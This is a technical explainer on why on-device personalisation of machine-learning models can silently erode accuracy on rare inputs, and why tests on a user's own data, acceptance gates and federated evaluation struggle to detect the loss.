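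Careful tuning is harder on a phone, because choosing settings for retention requires a test of retention. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that could replace the test, but neither how far the weights moved nor how the training loss changed distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others. They did find that less testing and searching was enough. Testing three of the nine areas led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine, and trying four combinations of settings usually worked as well as trying 21. Even four training runs would be too much for a phone, though. At the rate Geyko and colleagues measured for a history of 405 reviews, four runs would take about seven hours and nearly two full battery charges, before any testing.

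A developer could instead tune the settings once on a server, using volunteers' data, and ship them to everyone. Augenstein and colleagues already fine-tune with one learning rate for all users, though they chose it for the best personalised results. Settings chosen for retention might not suit everyone, because the right ones depend on the data. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, keeping the average loss below 2 points did not reduce the gain on chemistry, but it cut the gain on the bar exam from 23.3 points to 7.3. The volunteers' test would also have to include inputs that standard benchmarks lack, such as a meal description in Spanish typed into an app trained on English ones.

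## Why does training on common inputs change the answers to rare ones?

A network runs every input through the same weights, so a training step that corrects its answer to a common input usually changes its answers to other inputs too. For a single small step, the gradients give the size of these changes.

### One step on a common input

Suppose a phone takes one gradient step on a common input a, with learning rate r. The step changes each weight by −r times the slope of a's loss for that weight. To find the effect on a rare input b, multiply each change by the slope of b's loss for the same weight, then add up the results over all the weights:

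change in loss on b ≈ −r × (gradient for a · gradient for b)

The dot stands for an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the products. If the sum is positive, the step on a also reduces the loss on b, but if it is negative, the gradients oppose each other and the step increases that loss.

A model with two weights can show how training on a common input damages the answer to a rare one. The model multiplies each weight by the matching number in the input and adds the results. With weights (1, 1), it answers 2 to the common input (1, 1) and 1 to the rare input (1, 0). The common answer should now be 4, while the rare answer is already right. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for the common input is (−4, −4), so one step at a learning rate of 0.25 changes the weights to (2, 2). The model now correctly answers 4 to the common input, but its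 answer to the rare input has changed from 1 to 2.

| Input | Right answer | Weights (1, 1), before | Weights (2, 2), after | Weights (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), common | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 0), rare | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | not specified | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The model's answer to the common input is now exactly right, but its answer to the rare input has doubled. Its answer to (1, −1) is unchanged because the increases in the two weights cancel out. The weights (1, 3) would have fit both the common and the rare input, so the model had enough capacity. But nothing in the training data favoured (1, 3) over other weights that fit the common input, so the step went to the nearest of these. Training on both inputs together would have led to (1, 3), which is the idea behind replay.

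The formula can predict no change at the first step for an input that the global model handles perfectly, even when training makes the answer worse. In the example, the rare answer was exactly right at the start, so its loss was at its minimum and its gradient was zero. The formula therefore predicts no change, but the squared error rose from 0 to 1. In this model it is better to track the answer itself, which changes in proportion to the inner product of the two inputs. That product is 1 for (1, 1) and (1, 0), and 0 for (1, 1) and (1, −1).

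### From one step to a whole run

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tested how well calculations of this kind work for language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. For each fact they wanted to protect, they tracked the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the most probable wrong one. They made small changes to the weights in a few directions, measured how the margins responded, and used the results to predict the effect of new changes. The predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998.

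Yet five predictions of forgetting based on the same method failed. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any Su and Zhang had checked. They also had to use plain gradient descent, because with Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the responses stopped being proportional to the nudges after about ten steps. The gradient formula therefore explains why a step does damage but cannot predict the result of a night's training.

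A model can also run out of capacity. If (1, −1) had to keep its answer of 0 in the example above, no pair of weights would satisfy all three inputs. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) produced the same conflict in a language model with six million weights. After they trained it on 17,000 tokens per weight, it could not improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, even with a penalty for changing its earlier predictions. A model trained on only 20 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish without that loss. This may matter for phones, because developers often train compact models on very large amounts of text, in some cases as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. However, most of the models Marek and colleagues tested were tiny, and they inferred spare capacity from model size and training length rather than measuring it.

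### The right answer can survive behind a biased output

Tu and colleagues had shown that image classifiers lose most of their accuracy on categories missing from the fine-tuning data. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) investigated which part of the classifier fails. They took a network trained on photographs in 1,000 categories and fine-tuned it on images in a new style, using a random half of the categories in each of two collections, ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) and ImageNet-S (sketches). Averaged over both collections, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 81.3% on the categories used in fine-tuning and fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on the others.

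A classifier gives each category a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. For an absent category c, the probability splits into two factors:

probability of c = probability of the absent group × probability of c within that group

To classify a picture from a category absent from the fine-tuning data, the network has to favour the absent categories over the present ones and pick the right one among them. Mai and colleagues tested the second ability separately by allowing only absent categories as answers. During fine-tuning, accuracy on this test rose from 24.6% to 37.9% on ImageNet-R and from 29.6% to 55.2% on ImageNet-S. The network had therefore become better at telling absent categories apart. When all categories were allowed, it still got almost all of these pictures wrong because a present category had a higher logit than the right answer.

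The features, the numbers that the backbone passes to the last layer, had also improved. Mai and colleagues checked this by averaging the features of some labelled images in each category and assigning each test image to the category with the nearest average. On absent categories, this method's accuracy rose from 32.5% to 50.5%.

Their explanation again depends on inner products. In a simplified two-layer network, a training step moves the features of an absent-category image in roughly the same direction as those of the training images it most resembles. If sketches of wolves need the same adjustment as sketches of dogs, training on dogs helps with wolves. In the last layer, no training example has an absent category as its correct answer, so training pushes down the logits for all absent categories in much the same way. This leaves the differences between those logits mostly intact.

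### Adding a constant to the absent logits

If the absent logits are all too low by a similar amount, adding one constant to all of them should bring the lost accuracy back. Mai and colleagues chose the constant in three ways:

- **Average logit gap.** For each training image, they took the average logit of the present categories, leaving out the right answer, and subtracted the average logit of the absent ones. The constant is the mean of these differences.
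- **Pretend absences.** They set aside some of the present categories, fine-tuned on the rest, and chose the constant that balanced accuracy between the two groups. They repeated this with three different splits.
- **Test answers.** They used the test set itself to find the best constant. This is a reference point only, since a phone would not have the answers.

The table gives accuracy in percent and includes two further benchmarks. Office-Home contains images of everyday objects in several visual styles, and VTAB is a set of varied image collections.

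| | ImageNet-R and S: present | ImageNet-R and S: absent | Office-Home: present | Office-Home: absent | VTAB: present | VTAB: absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5 | 23.8 | 61.8 | 65.5 | 59.3 | 57.4 |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3 | 3.5 | 88.3 | 22.4 | 86.4 | 39.1 |
| With average logit gap | 80.3 | 30.5 | 87.7 | 44.9 | 85.3 | 48.2 |
| With pretend absences | 60.1 | 54.0 | 82.3 | 63.1 | 47.1 | 67.8 |
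| With test answers | 73.6 | 47.6 | 79.1 | 66.9 | 75.6 | 62.8 |

Using the average logit gap lowered accuracy on the present categories by about a point or less and recovered part or all of the loss on the absent ones. It also takes little compute, because it needs only the logits for the training images. The method of pretend absences recovered more but required three extra rounds of fine-tuning, which would be a lot for a phone. It also overcorrected on VTAB, where it reduced overall accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%, slightly below the original model.

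### Where the correction stops working

Most of these experiments used a random half of the categories, whereas one person's photographs may cover a handful of related ones. When Mai and colleagues fine-tuned on fewer categories or on a closely related group, the benefits for absent categories shrank. Training on dogs or other animals does little for televisions and trucks. Plain gradient descent with momentum worked across a wide range of settings, but Adam and similar optimisers did noticeable damage unless the learning rate was low enough.

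The correction looks least promising on the camera-trap data, which is probably the closest to phone use. There, fine-tuning reduced accuracy on absent species from 33.9% to 27.3%, even when they were the only permitted answers. Adding the same constant to every absent species' logit cannot repair that loss, because it leaves their order unchanged. Mai and colleagues attribute the loss to changes over time, such as seasons and migration, which made even the same species look different in the training and test images.

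The correction also requires a list of the absent categories. A phone can make that list for an image classifier with fixed categories and labelled training data, but the phrase "call poison control" is not a category in a speech recogniser. The recogniser produces it piece by piece from sounds or letters that also occur in everyday commands, so the phone has no group of logits for absent categories to raise. A plant that the user has photographed only twice is also difficult, because it is present in the data but the classifier may still mistake it for one of the plants in hundreds of other photographs.

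### When the features themselves are distorted

Fine-tuning can also leave the features inconsistent with one another. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues compared full fine-tuning, which trains the whole network, with training only the last layer, or head (*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, 2022). Across ten tests on images unlike the training data, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% accuracy and head-only training averaged 66.2%. Full fine-tuning did better on new images like the training data, averaging 85.1% compared with 82.9%.

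A numerical version of their toy example shows the cause. Suppose a backbone with weights (1, 1) turns an input into a single feature, and a head multiplies that feature by v. The right answer for both (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 2, but the training data contains only (1, 0). Training the head alone sets v to 2, which gives the right answer for both inputs.

If the head starts at 0 and both layers train in very small steps, the head rises to about 1.25 and the first backbone weight to about 1.60, giving the required product of 2. The second backbone weight stays at 1, because the input (1, 0) never uses it. The answer to (0, 1) is therefore about 1.25, when it should be 2. The head has adapted to the changed features of the training data, so it gives wrong answers for inputs whose features stayed the same.

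Stopping training earlier did not solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the unfamiliar test images to choose the best stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3% accuracy, against 67.1% for head-only training. Their theory applies only when the original features are good and the test inputs are well outside the training data. When they started from a network with worse features, full fine-tuning did better on the unfamiliar images too, by 71% to 66%.

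The effect also requires a head that fits badly at the start. If v had started at 2 in the toy example, neither layer would have changed because there was no error to correct. When Kumar and colleagues trained the head first and then the whole network, accuracy on unfamiliar images averaged 68.9%, higher than with either method alone. The features also changed 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning.

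The state of the head before training largely explains why the two accounts differ. Kumar and colleagues mostly attached a new, randomly initialised head, while Mai and colleagues started from a classifier whose head already fitted the features. A phone that continues training the network it came with is closer to the second case, so biased logits are the more likely cause of its losses on rare inputs. Feature distortion is a greater risk if the developer adds a new head for the phone to train, for instance to recognise user-defined categories.

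Jiang and Lin use the distortion argument to motivate their method for personalised models, and they note the same exception for a well-fitted head. Kumar and colleagues proved that such a head prevents the damage, but only for a linear model with perfect features.

Freezing the head does not necessarily help either. When Mai and colleagues did this on Office-Home, accuracy on absent categories, measured from the features alone, fell from 73.7% to 69.5%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 75.8%. They suspect that a network with a frozen head can suppress the absent categories only by changing its features.

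### Masked and erased knowledge

Masked knowledge is still in the network, but the output no longer reflects it. A small correction can bring it back, whereas erased knowledge is gone from the weights and the network has to learn it again. The user gets the same wrong answer in either case.

Masking can turn into erasure if training goes on long enough. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the omitted rules, but when one appeared earlier in a sequence, they could still interpret it and predict what came next. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

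Suppression and erasure also depend differently on the learning rate. Training on the remaining rules consistently pushes the weights in the direction that suppresses the deleted ones, so the time until suppression is proportional to 1 / learning rate. Erasure comes from the random part of each step, which varies with the examples in the batch. Random steps partly cancel out, so they take much longer to move the weights a given distance, and the time until erasure is proportional to 1 / learning rate². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time until suppression but quadruples the time until erasure.

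Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, and its internal representation of French broke down only after that. When French text was added back to the training data before the breakdown, the model recovered its French immediately, but after the breakdown it relearned French much less easily. In larger models fine-tuned to use particular code formatting, the delay between the change in output and the breakdown of the representation appeared only in some cases.

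If the same applies to phones, the first night of personalisation might mostly mask rare abilities, and the random drift over later rounds could then erase them. Nobody seems to have tested this with adapters over months of real use.

Some knowledge disappears much sooner. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models learned facts about one set of people and were then fine-tuned on another. Performance on the original facts collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people. This also happened in a simplified model without attention layers, which relate words to one another. That suggests the new training mainly altered the feed-forward layers, which store associations such as a person's birthplace.

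The type of training data may explain the difference. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned on a narrower selection of what the models had already learned, while the experiment on individuals added new facts that had to be stored in the same layers as the old ones. Personalisation can involve both, since a user may narrow the data by repeating the same twelve commands and add new facts by entering the names of new colleagues.

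A language model can also fail to produce an answer it still ranks fairly highly. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that text generators commonly discard all but the most probable next tokens before choosing one, which can remove the right answer to a question about an obscure fact. If fine-tuning lowers a rare answer's probability only slightly, but enough to put it below the cut-off, the model will never produce it.

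### Does a network lose rare knowledge first?

An input can be rare for one user but common in the original training data. A vegetarian may never photograph a steak, but the global model probably trained on thousands of photos of steak. Most research on which examples networks forget is instead about examples that were unusual in the original training data.

Even when the task doesn't change, a network in training forgets some examples more than others. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018), Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues counted how often a network got a training example right and later got it wrong. This happened repeatedly with some examples and never with others, and networks of different designs tended to forget the same ones.

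*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) analyses a case closer to personalisation. A simple model first learns one set of examples perfectly, then trains only on a second set that contains no rare or mislabelled examples. It eventually forgets the rare and mislabelled examples from the first set, the mislabelled ones much faster, but it does not forget examples that were merely complex. This supports the idea that rare knowledge is especially easy to lose, but the proof assumes that training never ends and that the model is far simpler than any a phone would use.

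Compression provides indirect evidence, because it too can harm some inputs much more than others while barely changing average accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues removed 90% of the weights from image classifiers. Average accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 categories changed by significantly more or less than the average.

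For about a tenth of the test images, the compressed networks' most common answer differed from the original networks'. People who examined a sample of these images judged that 44% required a fine distinction between similar categories, compared with 9% of other images. They also found that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. The uncompressed network was right on only 40% of the affected images. Many of the affected images were therefore difficult or ambiguous, but not necessarily rare.

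Phone models are often compressed before personalisation begins. Hooker and colleagues studied compression, not fine-tuning, and found that storing weights at lower precision, the more usual method on phones, did less damage than removing weights. Storing weights at 8 bits each significantly affected 119 to 144 categories. Accuracy on some unusual inputs may therefore already be low before training on the phone begins.

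The best evidence on individual facts in fine-tuned language models comes from Su and Zhang, who compared each fact's margin with a measure of how much its sensitivity to weight changes shifted during a trial run. In 31% of cases the margin was larger, and none of those facts was forgotten in 44,976 checks. All 4,223 instances of forgetting involved the remaining facts, though most of those survived too. The facts did not differ systematically in how often the model had seen them, so the experiment shows that the margin matters, but not that rarity does. Rare facts may well have smaller margins, but that is an inference.

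A small margin is most dangerous when a common input resembles the rare one but needs a different answer. For example, "call poison control" is probably uncommon in the source recordings, and it starts with the same word as the calls this speaker makes every day.

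## Why does a test on the user's own data miss the loss?

A test drawn from one user's data consists mostly of that user's common inputs, so a personalised model can score well on it after becoming much worse at rare ones. A phone seldom has other test data. The usual safeguard is an acceptance gate, in which the phone trains a new model on part of the user's data, compares it with the old one on the rest, and installs it only if it does better.

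A phone that trains unattended needs some check on each new model before using it. Sim, Chandorkar and colleagues simulated many rounds of training in *Robust Continuous On-Device Personalization for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) and found that a speech recogniser could drift significantly if the phone accepted every new model.

### A trial on hundreds of thousands of phones

The largest published test of this kind comes from Google. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*, studied a keyboard model with 1.4 million weights that predicts the next word. They used federated evaluation, in which phones measure a model's performance locally and send only summary figures to the developer. Each phone took five steps:

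1. It split the user's stored text by time, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. It measured the global model's accuracy on the test part.
3. It fine-tuned a copy on the training part, in most runs for one pass or about 5,000 tokens, whichever came first.
4. It measured the copy's accuracy on the same test part.
5. It sent the change in accuracy to the server.

The best of nine training settings raised average accuracy from 0.166 to 0.19, a relative gain of 14.5%. At this setting, 47% of users gained at least 0.02, and the rest gained less or lost accuracy. Another setting lowered average accuracy by 0.019. Wang and colleagues give the number of reporting devices as over 500,000 in one part of their paper and over 300,000 in another.

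The average also hid differences between users. At one of the larger batch sizes, the average gain was 0.015 with a learning rate of 1.0 and 0.018 with a rate of 0.1. Yet more users gained at least 0.02 with the higher rate (39% against 29%), and more had large losses.

Because personalisation makes the model worse for some users, Wang and colleagues propose a gate that would deploy a personalised model "if and only if it makes the user's experience better". They give no threshold, and the phones never used the personalised models for live suggestions, so the gate remained untested.

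Their histograms show how results vary between users but reduce each user to a single number. Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of tokens, so a word that someone types 300 times counts 300 times as much as a word they type once. If the model gets better at a common phrase such as "see you soon" and worse at rarely typed names of medicines, accuracy measured on the phone will almost certainly rise.

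### When a gain outweighs a loss

Suppose a share q of a user's inputs falls outside what they usually send. Then:

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy on usual inputs + q × accuracy on the rest

In the image benchmark by Jiang and Lin, fine-tuning took accuracy from about 64% to 87.8% on a client's own photographs and to 32.6% on other clients'. Treating these as the usual inputs and the rest gives the following results, in percent:

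| Share of the rest (q) | Global model | Personalised model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3 | 87.8 | +23.5 |
| 2 | 64.3 | 86.7 | +22.4 |
| 10 | 64.3 | 82.3 | +18.0 |
| 25 | 64.3 | 74.0 | +9.7 |
| 50 | 64.3 | 60.2 | −4.1 |

The two models have equal overall accuracy when q equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, which is 23.5 / (23.5 + 31.7), or about 43%. Below that share, the personalised model scores higher overall. At 2%, overall accuracy rises by about 22 points while accuracy on the rest halves. The split between the two sets of photographs is approximate because their subjects overlap.

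When a gate accepts the model at 2%, this user does get more right answers than before. But the score weights every input equally, even though some rare inputs matter more than their frequency suggests.

The break-even share is lower when personalisation gains less. It is about 28% in the benchmark's milder setting and about 10% for the handwriting recogniser that Tu and colleagues personalised. Characters missing from the recogniser's training data made up a larger share of its test than that, so a gate would have rejected the model, judging by the average figures. In the milder image setting, a gate would also have rejected some of the more elaborate methods, including APFL and Ditto, which averaged 68.7% and 71.1% on clients' own photographs, below the global model's 73.2%. A gate can therefore catch training that fails on the usual inputs, and it can catch forgetting if the test contains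 enough of what the model forgot.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

Even when the test includes the affected inputs, comparing the two models' average scores does not reveal which answers changed. Suppose the old model gets 80 of 100 test items right, and the new one fixes 14 errors but gets 6 items wrong that the old one got right. The comparison shows only a rise from 80% to 88%, not the six new errors.

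Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measure forgetting and backward transfer separately. Forgetting is the share of questions that a model answers correctly before training and incorrectly after it, and backward transfer is the share that go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is backward transfer minus forgetting. They argue that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

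Their tests use multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses create false changes. Two models that guess at random on two-option questions would show 25% forgetting although neither knew anything. If accuracy is a before training and b after it, and each question has k options, the expected forgetting from guesswork is:

(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

The first factor estimates the share of questions the old model got right by luck, and the second is the share the new model gets wrong. With four options and 80% accuracy for both models, their product is 1.3%, which Harmon and colleagues subtract from the count.

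They compared Qwen2.5, a general model with seven billion weights, with a version trained further on code. The fall in average accuracy suggested little forgetting, but the count by question showed a moderate amount. Some of that may not be lost knowledge, because models trained on code sometimes answered with a program, which made the answer hard to extract. The models also chose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged model could answer a question differently a second time, and the correction for guessing may not remove all such changes.

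Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, cite this work on hidden gains and losses, and their own results contain a clear example at the level of whole subjects. They fine-tuned the same general model on questions about written passages, many of which require counting or arithmetic. The average over 15 general tests hardly moved (scores in percent):

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
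| Logic questions | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Science questions | 51.4 | 59.9 |
| General knowledge | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| Mathematics problems | 39.3 | 33.4 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 63.3 | 63.1 |

They trained another adapter, closer to phone use, to classify requests to a voice assistant. With this adapter, the model's score on mathematics problems fell from 39.3% to zero. A gate that tested only assistant requests could not have detected this drop.

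### Inputs that never reach the test

If a user has never sent a certain category of input, a test on their own data contains no examples of it. The share q is then zero in the test, whatever it is later, so accuracy on those inputs drops out of the formula. For example, a speaker may never have said "call poison control". Even if they had said it once or twice, the test would give only a very rough estimate of how well the model handles the phrase.

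Splitting the data by time is realistic, but the test then covers only a short period. If a phone keeps thirty days of examples and its owner uses it at a steady rate, a test on the latest fifth covers six days. Things the owner says only on holiday or in winter will usually fall outside those six days.

Rare words can be hard to find even across many phones. In *The Gift of Feedback*, Zhou, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2023) trained Google's shared speech model on users' corrections, through federated learning, to teach it new words. They listed 241 words from current events, technology and popular culture, and trained on recordings that contained one of these words and whose transcript the user had edited. After 300 rounds of training, about half the words had not appeared. To test the model on the listed words, they had to write or collect four or five sentences for each one and synthesise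 the speech.

They also ran a simulation on a server, where they had recordings of other speech to test on. Fine-tuning the whole model only on recordings with rare words lowered the word error rate on such recordings from 45.5% to 31.4%. On a general set of medium-length recordings, the rate more than doubled, from 3.7% to 7.8%. If they had tested only on the kind of speech they trained on, they would have seen only the improvement.

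### Who supplies the right answers?

A test on the user's own data needs the right answer to each item. The phone has only two sources of answers, the user's corrections and the model's own output, and both can hide forgetting.

If the gate uses only transcripts that the user has corrected, every test item is one that the old model got wrong, except where the user made the edit for another reason. The old model therefore scores close to zero, and the new model can hardly do worse. A phrase that the old model transcribed correctly never enters the test because it needed no correction, so the gate cannot detect that the new model has forgotten it.

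The alternative is to treat every uncorrected transcript as right. Suppose the old model transcribes 90 of 100 test recordings correctly, and the user corrects two of the ten errors. The phone then has 98 reference transcripts that match the old model's output and two that the user corrected, so the old model scores 98%. A new model that transcribed all 100 recordings perfectly would score only 92%, because its eight other improvements would count as errors. A model that fixed only the two errors the user corrected and repeated the other eight would score 100%.

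Users leave errors alone for many reasons. *Federated Learning with Noisy User Feedback* (2022) gives the example of an assistant that plays a different song by the right band. The listener may let it play, which looks like approval, or may interrupt the correct song after changing their mind. Edits can also mislead, because many revise what the user meant to say, and the edited text no longer matches the recording. When Zhou and colleagues trained on all edited transcripts, the shared speech model quickly became much worse.

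*Personalization of End-to-end Speech Recognition On Mobile Devices For Named Entities* compares several sources of labels. The experiment used recordings full of difficult names, and human transcripts served as the final reference. The columns for names and other words show recall, the percentage of those words that the model recognised:

| Labels used for training | Names | Other words | Word error rate |
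|---|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 2.7 | 76.0 | 67.2 |
| The model's own transcripts | 3.5 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Own transcripts with names corrected | 68.2 | 61.3 | 63.8 |
| Fully correct transcripts | 77.1 | 80.1 | 50.4 |

Training on the model's own transcripts taught it almost no names, since it had hardly ever produced them, and it recognised fewer of the other words. Training on transcripts with only the names corrected, as a busy user might plausibly do, greatly improved name recognition and lowered the overall error rate. A gate based on that rate would have accepted the model, even though recall of the other words had fallen by nearly 15 points.

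Self-labelling can work. *Consistency Based Unsupervised Self-training For ASR Personalisation* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues at Samsung, 2024) describes a version that reduced the word error rate by a relative 17.3% on the unlabelled recordings used for training and 8.1% on held-out recordings. A good training method can evidently learn something useful from a model's own imperfect transcripts, but that does not make them a reliable test. The gain was about twice as large on the training recordings as on the held-out ones, which is also a reason to keep test recordings out of training.

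### Users may stop sending what fails

A person whose phone mishears a request may type it instead, or open the app by hand. If they do this every time, the failing request disappears from their data. In the image example, with q at 2%, the personalised model's overall accuracy would be 86.7%. If the user stopped sending that 2% of inputs, measured accuracy would rise to 87.8% although the model had not changed. The next round of training would also have fewer examples to help the model relearn the lost ability.

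This account of how people behave is plausible, but there seems to be no published measurement of it for personalised models. Some users might instead repeat the failed request several times, which would make it count for more in the test.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) discusses a related difficulty in medicine. The results of a blood test that predicts cancer are likely to change what patients and doctors do next, so there may be no way to find out what the right answer would have been.

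### Small losses over many rounds

Most of Feng and colleagues' paper is about "bio-creep", a gradual decline that can occur when a regulator approves a series of updates, comparing each with the previous one. They simulated classifiers judged on sensitivity, the share of ill people a test detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points.

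In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated between updates. Every update was acceptable compared with the one before it, but each pair of updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. Because each update was compared only with the latest approved version, both measures could fall well below their starting values.

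Always comparing with the original version can let large declines pass after a period of improvement. In a second simulation, the proposed updates first improved steadily and then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. By then they were so far above the original that they passed even after declining sharply. Comparing with the latest version gave the best average results in this simulation. Two stricter policies required an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. They controlled the decline in the first simulation and still allowed general improvement in the second.

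Feng and colleagues' guarantees against gradual decline assumed a stable population of patients. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), such guarantees do not hold when the data change over time. One person's requests change when they move house, start a new job or go on holiday.

On a phone, rare abilities can decline without the overall score falling. Suppose each round of training adds half a point of accuracy on the usual 98% of inputs and removes three points on the rare 2%. Overall accuracy then rises by 0.43 points per round. After ten rounds, the model is 4.3 points better overall and 30 points worse on rare inputs. It would pass a comparison with any earlier version, including the original, unless the test also included examples from outside the user's data.

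## How many rare inputs would it take to notice the loss?

About 15 labelled examples are enough to detect a large loss on one kind of input. If that kind makes up 1 in 1,000 of a user's inputs, one phone needs roughly 300 days to collect them. A few hundred phones together could collect them in a day, but the developer would then have to pick out the right examples and judge the model's answers without seeing any user's data.

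### Counting on one phone

Suppose a phone draws a 200-item test set at random from its owner's inputs. If one kind of input makes up 1 in 1,000 of those inputs, the test set has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of containing no examples of it and a 16% chance of containing exactly one. A single right or wrong answer is not enough to distinguish forgetting from bad luck.

If accuracy on a rare kind of input fell from 64.3% to 32.6%, as it did on other clients' photographs in Jiang and Lin's benchmark, a phone could usually detect the loss with 15 labelled examples of that kind. An undamaged model would get nine or ten right on average. If the phone raises an alarm when the model gets six or fewer right, an undamaged model would set it off 4.8% of the time and the damaged one 81% of the time. This meets a common standard for such tests of at most 5% false alarms and at least an 80% chance of detecting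 a real loss.

For smaller losses, a standard approximation gives the number of examples needed, where a is the accuracy before training and b the accuracy after it:

examples ≈ [(1.645 × √(a(1 − a)) + 0.842 × √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]²

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. The formula divides by the square of the loss, a − b, so halving the loss roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. For the large fall, the approximation gives 14 examples, one fewer than the exact calculation. The table assumes 50 inputs a day.

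| Accuracy on the rare kind | Examples needed | Wait if it is 1 in 100 inputs | Wait if it is 1 in 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64.3% to 32.6% | 15 | 30 days | 300 days |
| 64.3% to 44.3% | 37 | 74 days | 2 years |
| 64.3% to 54.3% | 146 | 292 days | 8 years |
| 64.3% to 59.3% | 578 | 3 years | 32 years |

These waits are optimistic because they assume that the phone can recognise the rare kind of input, has the right answer every time, and knows how accurate the global model was on it. If the user supplies the right answer only one time in ten, each wait becomes ten times as long. The calculation also treats the examples as independent, but 15 recordings of one phrase in one voice carry less information than 15 different phrases.

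The model also has to stay the same while the examples build up. With monthly training, which Leontiadis and colleagues expect, only 1,500 inputs arrive between rounds. On average, 1.5 of them are of the rare kind, and there is a 22% chance that none are. A tally kept for 300 days would mix results from about ten models.

A phone would probably need to test many kinds of rare input. If it tested 100 kinds, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an undamaged model would trigger five false alarms on average. Detecting even the large fall, while keeping the chance of any false alarm across all 100 tests below 5%, would take about 40 examples of each kind.

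### What a perfect score rules out

If a model fails on a share f of inputs, the chance that it gets n in a row right is (1 − f)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

After 30 right answers in a row on a rare kind of input, the failure rate could still be 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 300 right answers in a row. If a device receives 50 inputs a day and 1 in 1,000 is of the rare kind, it will take more than 16 years to receive 300 of them.

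The same rule limits what an ordinary test on a phone can show. A model that makes no errors on 200 randomly chosen inputs could still have an overall error rate of 1.5%. That is 15 times the share of a kind of input that makes up 0.1% of the total, so the model could fail on every input of that kind. A kind of input that doesn't appear among a month's 1,500 inputs could still make up 1 in 500, or one every ten days on average.

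### Adding up results from many phones

Three hundred phones that each handle 50 inputs a day handle 15,000 in total, about 15 of them of the rare kind. If the developer doesn't know how accurate the global model is on that kind, it can leave a random group of phones on the global model and compare them with the personalised phones. Detecting the large fall this way takes about 30 rare inputs from each group. Bonawitz and colleagues report that Google already runs live A/B experiments like this on its shared models.

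Personalisation complicates the calculation because every phone has a different model. Suppose training damages the rare ability on one phone in 20. Average accuracy over all the phones then falls by only 1.6 points, and detecting that takes about 5,700 rare examples, or 5.7 million inputs in total. A fleet of 100,000 phones would handle that many in little more than a day. The developer would learn that its training method does some harm and could change it for everyone, but would not know which phones were damaged. Finding them would require enough rare examples from each phone, which would again take a long time.

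*Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (Oh and Bui, 2026) describes a related problem in systems that combine adapters from many users. An affected group may be too small to change the overall scores, and the server may not be able to distinguish useful adaptation from forgetting. The paper is a conceptual analysis, so it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Phones should also report how many examples they tested and how many they got right, so that the server can calculate accuracy from the totals. Suppose one phone transcribes its only example of a rare phrase correctly, while another gets all nine of its examples wrong. The average of their accuracy rates is 50%, although only one transcript in ten was right.

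Stricker, Peregrina and colleagues (2026), in *FLAM*, found that this kind of error can be large. They compared averages of four simulated participants' scores with the scores on all the data together. Overall accuracy matched when they weighted each participant by its number of examples. Precision, the share of a classifier's answers for a category that are correct, was off by as much as 0.39 on a scale of 0 to 1. That error occurred on image data in which some categories belonged to only one participant, as a rare input might.

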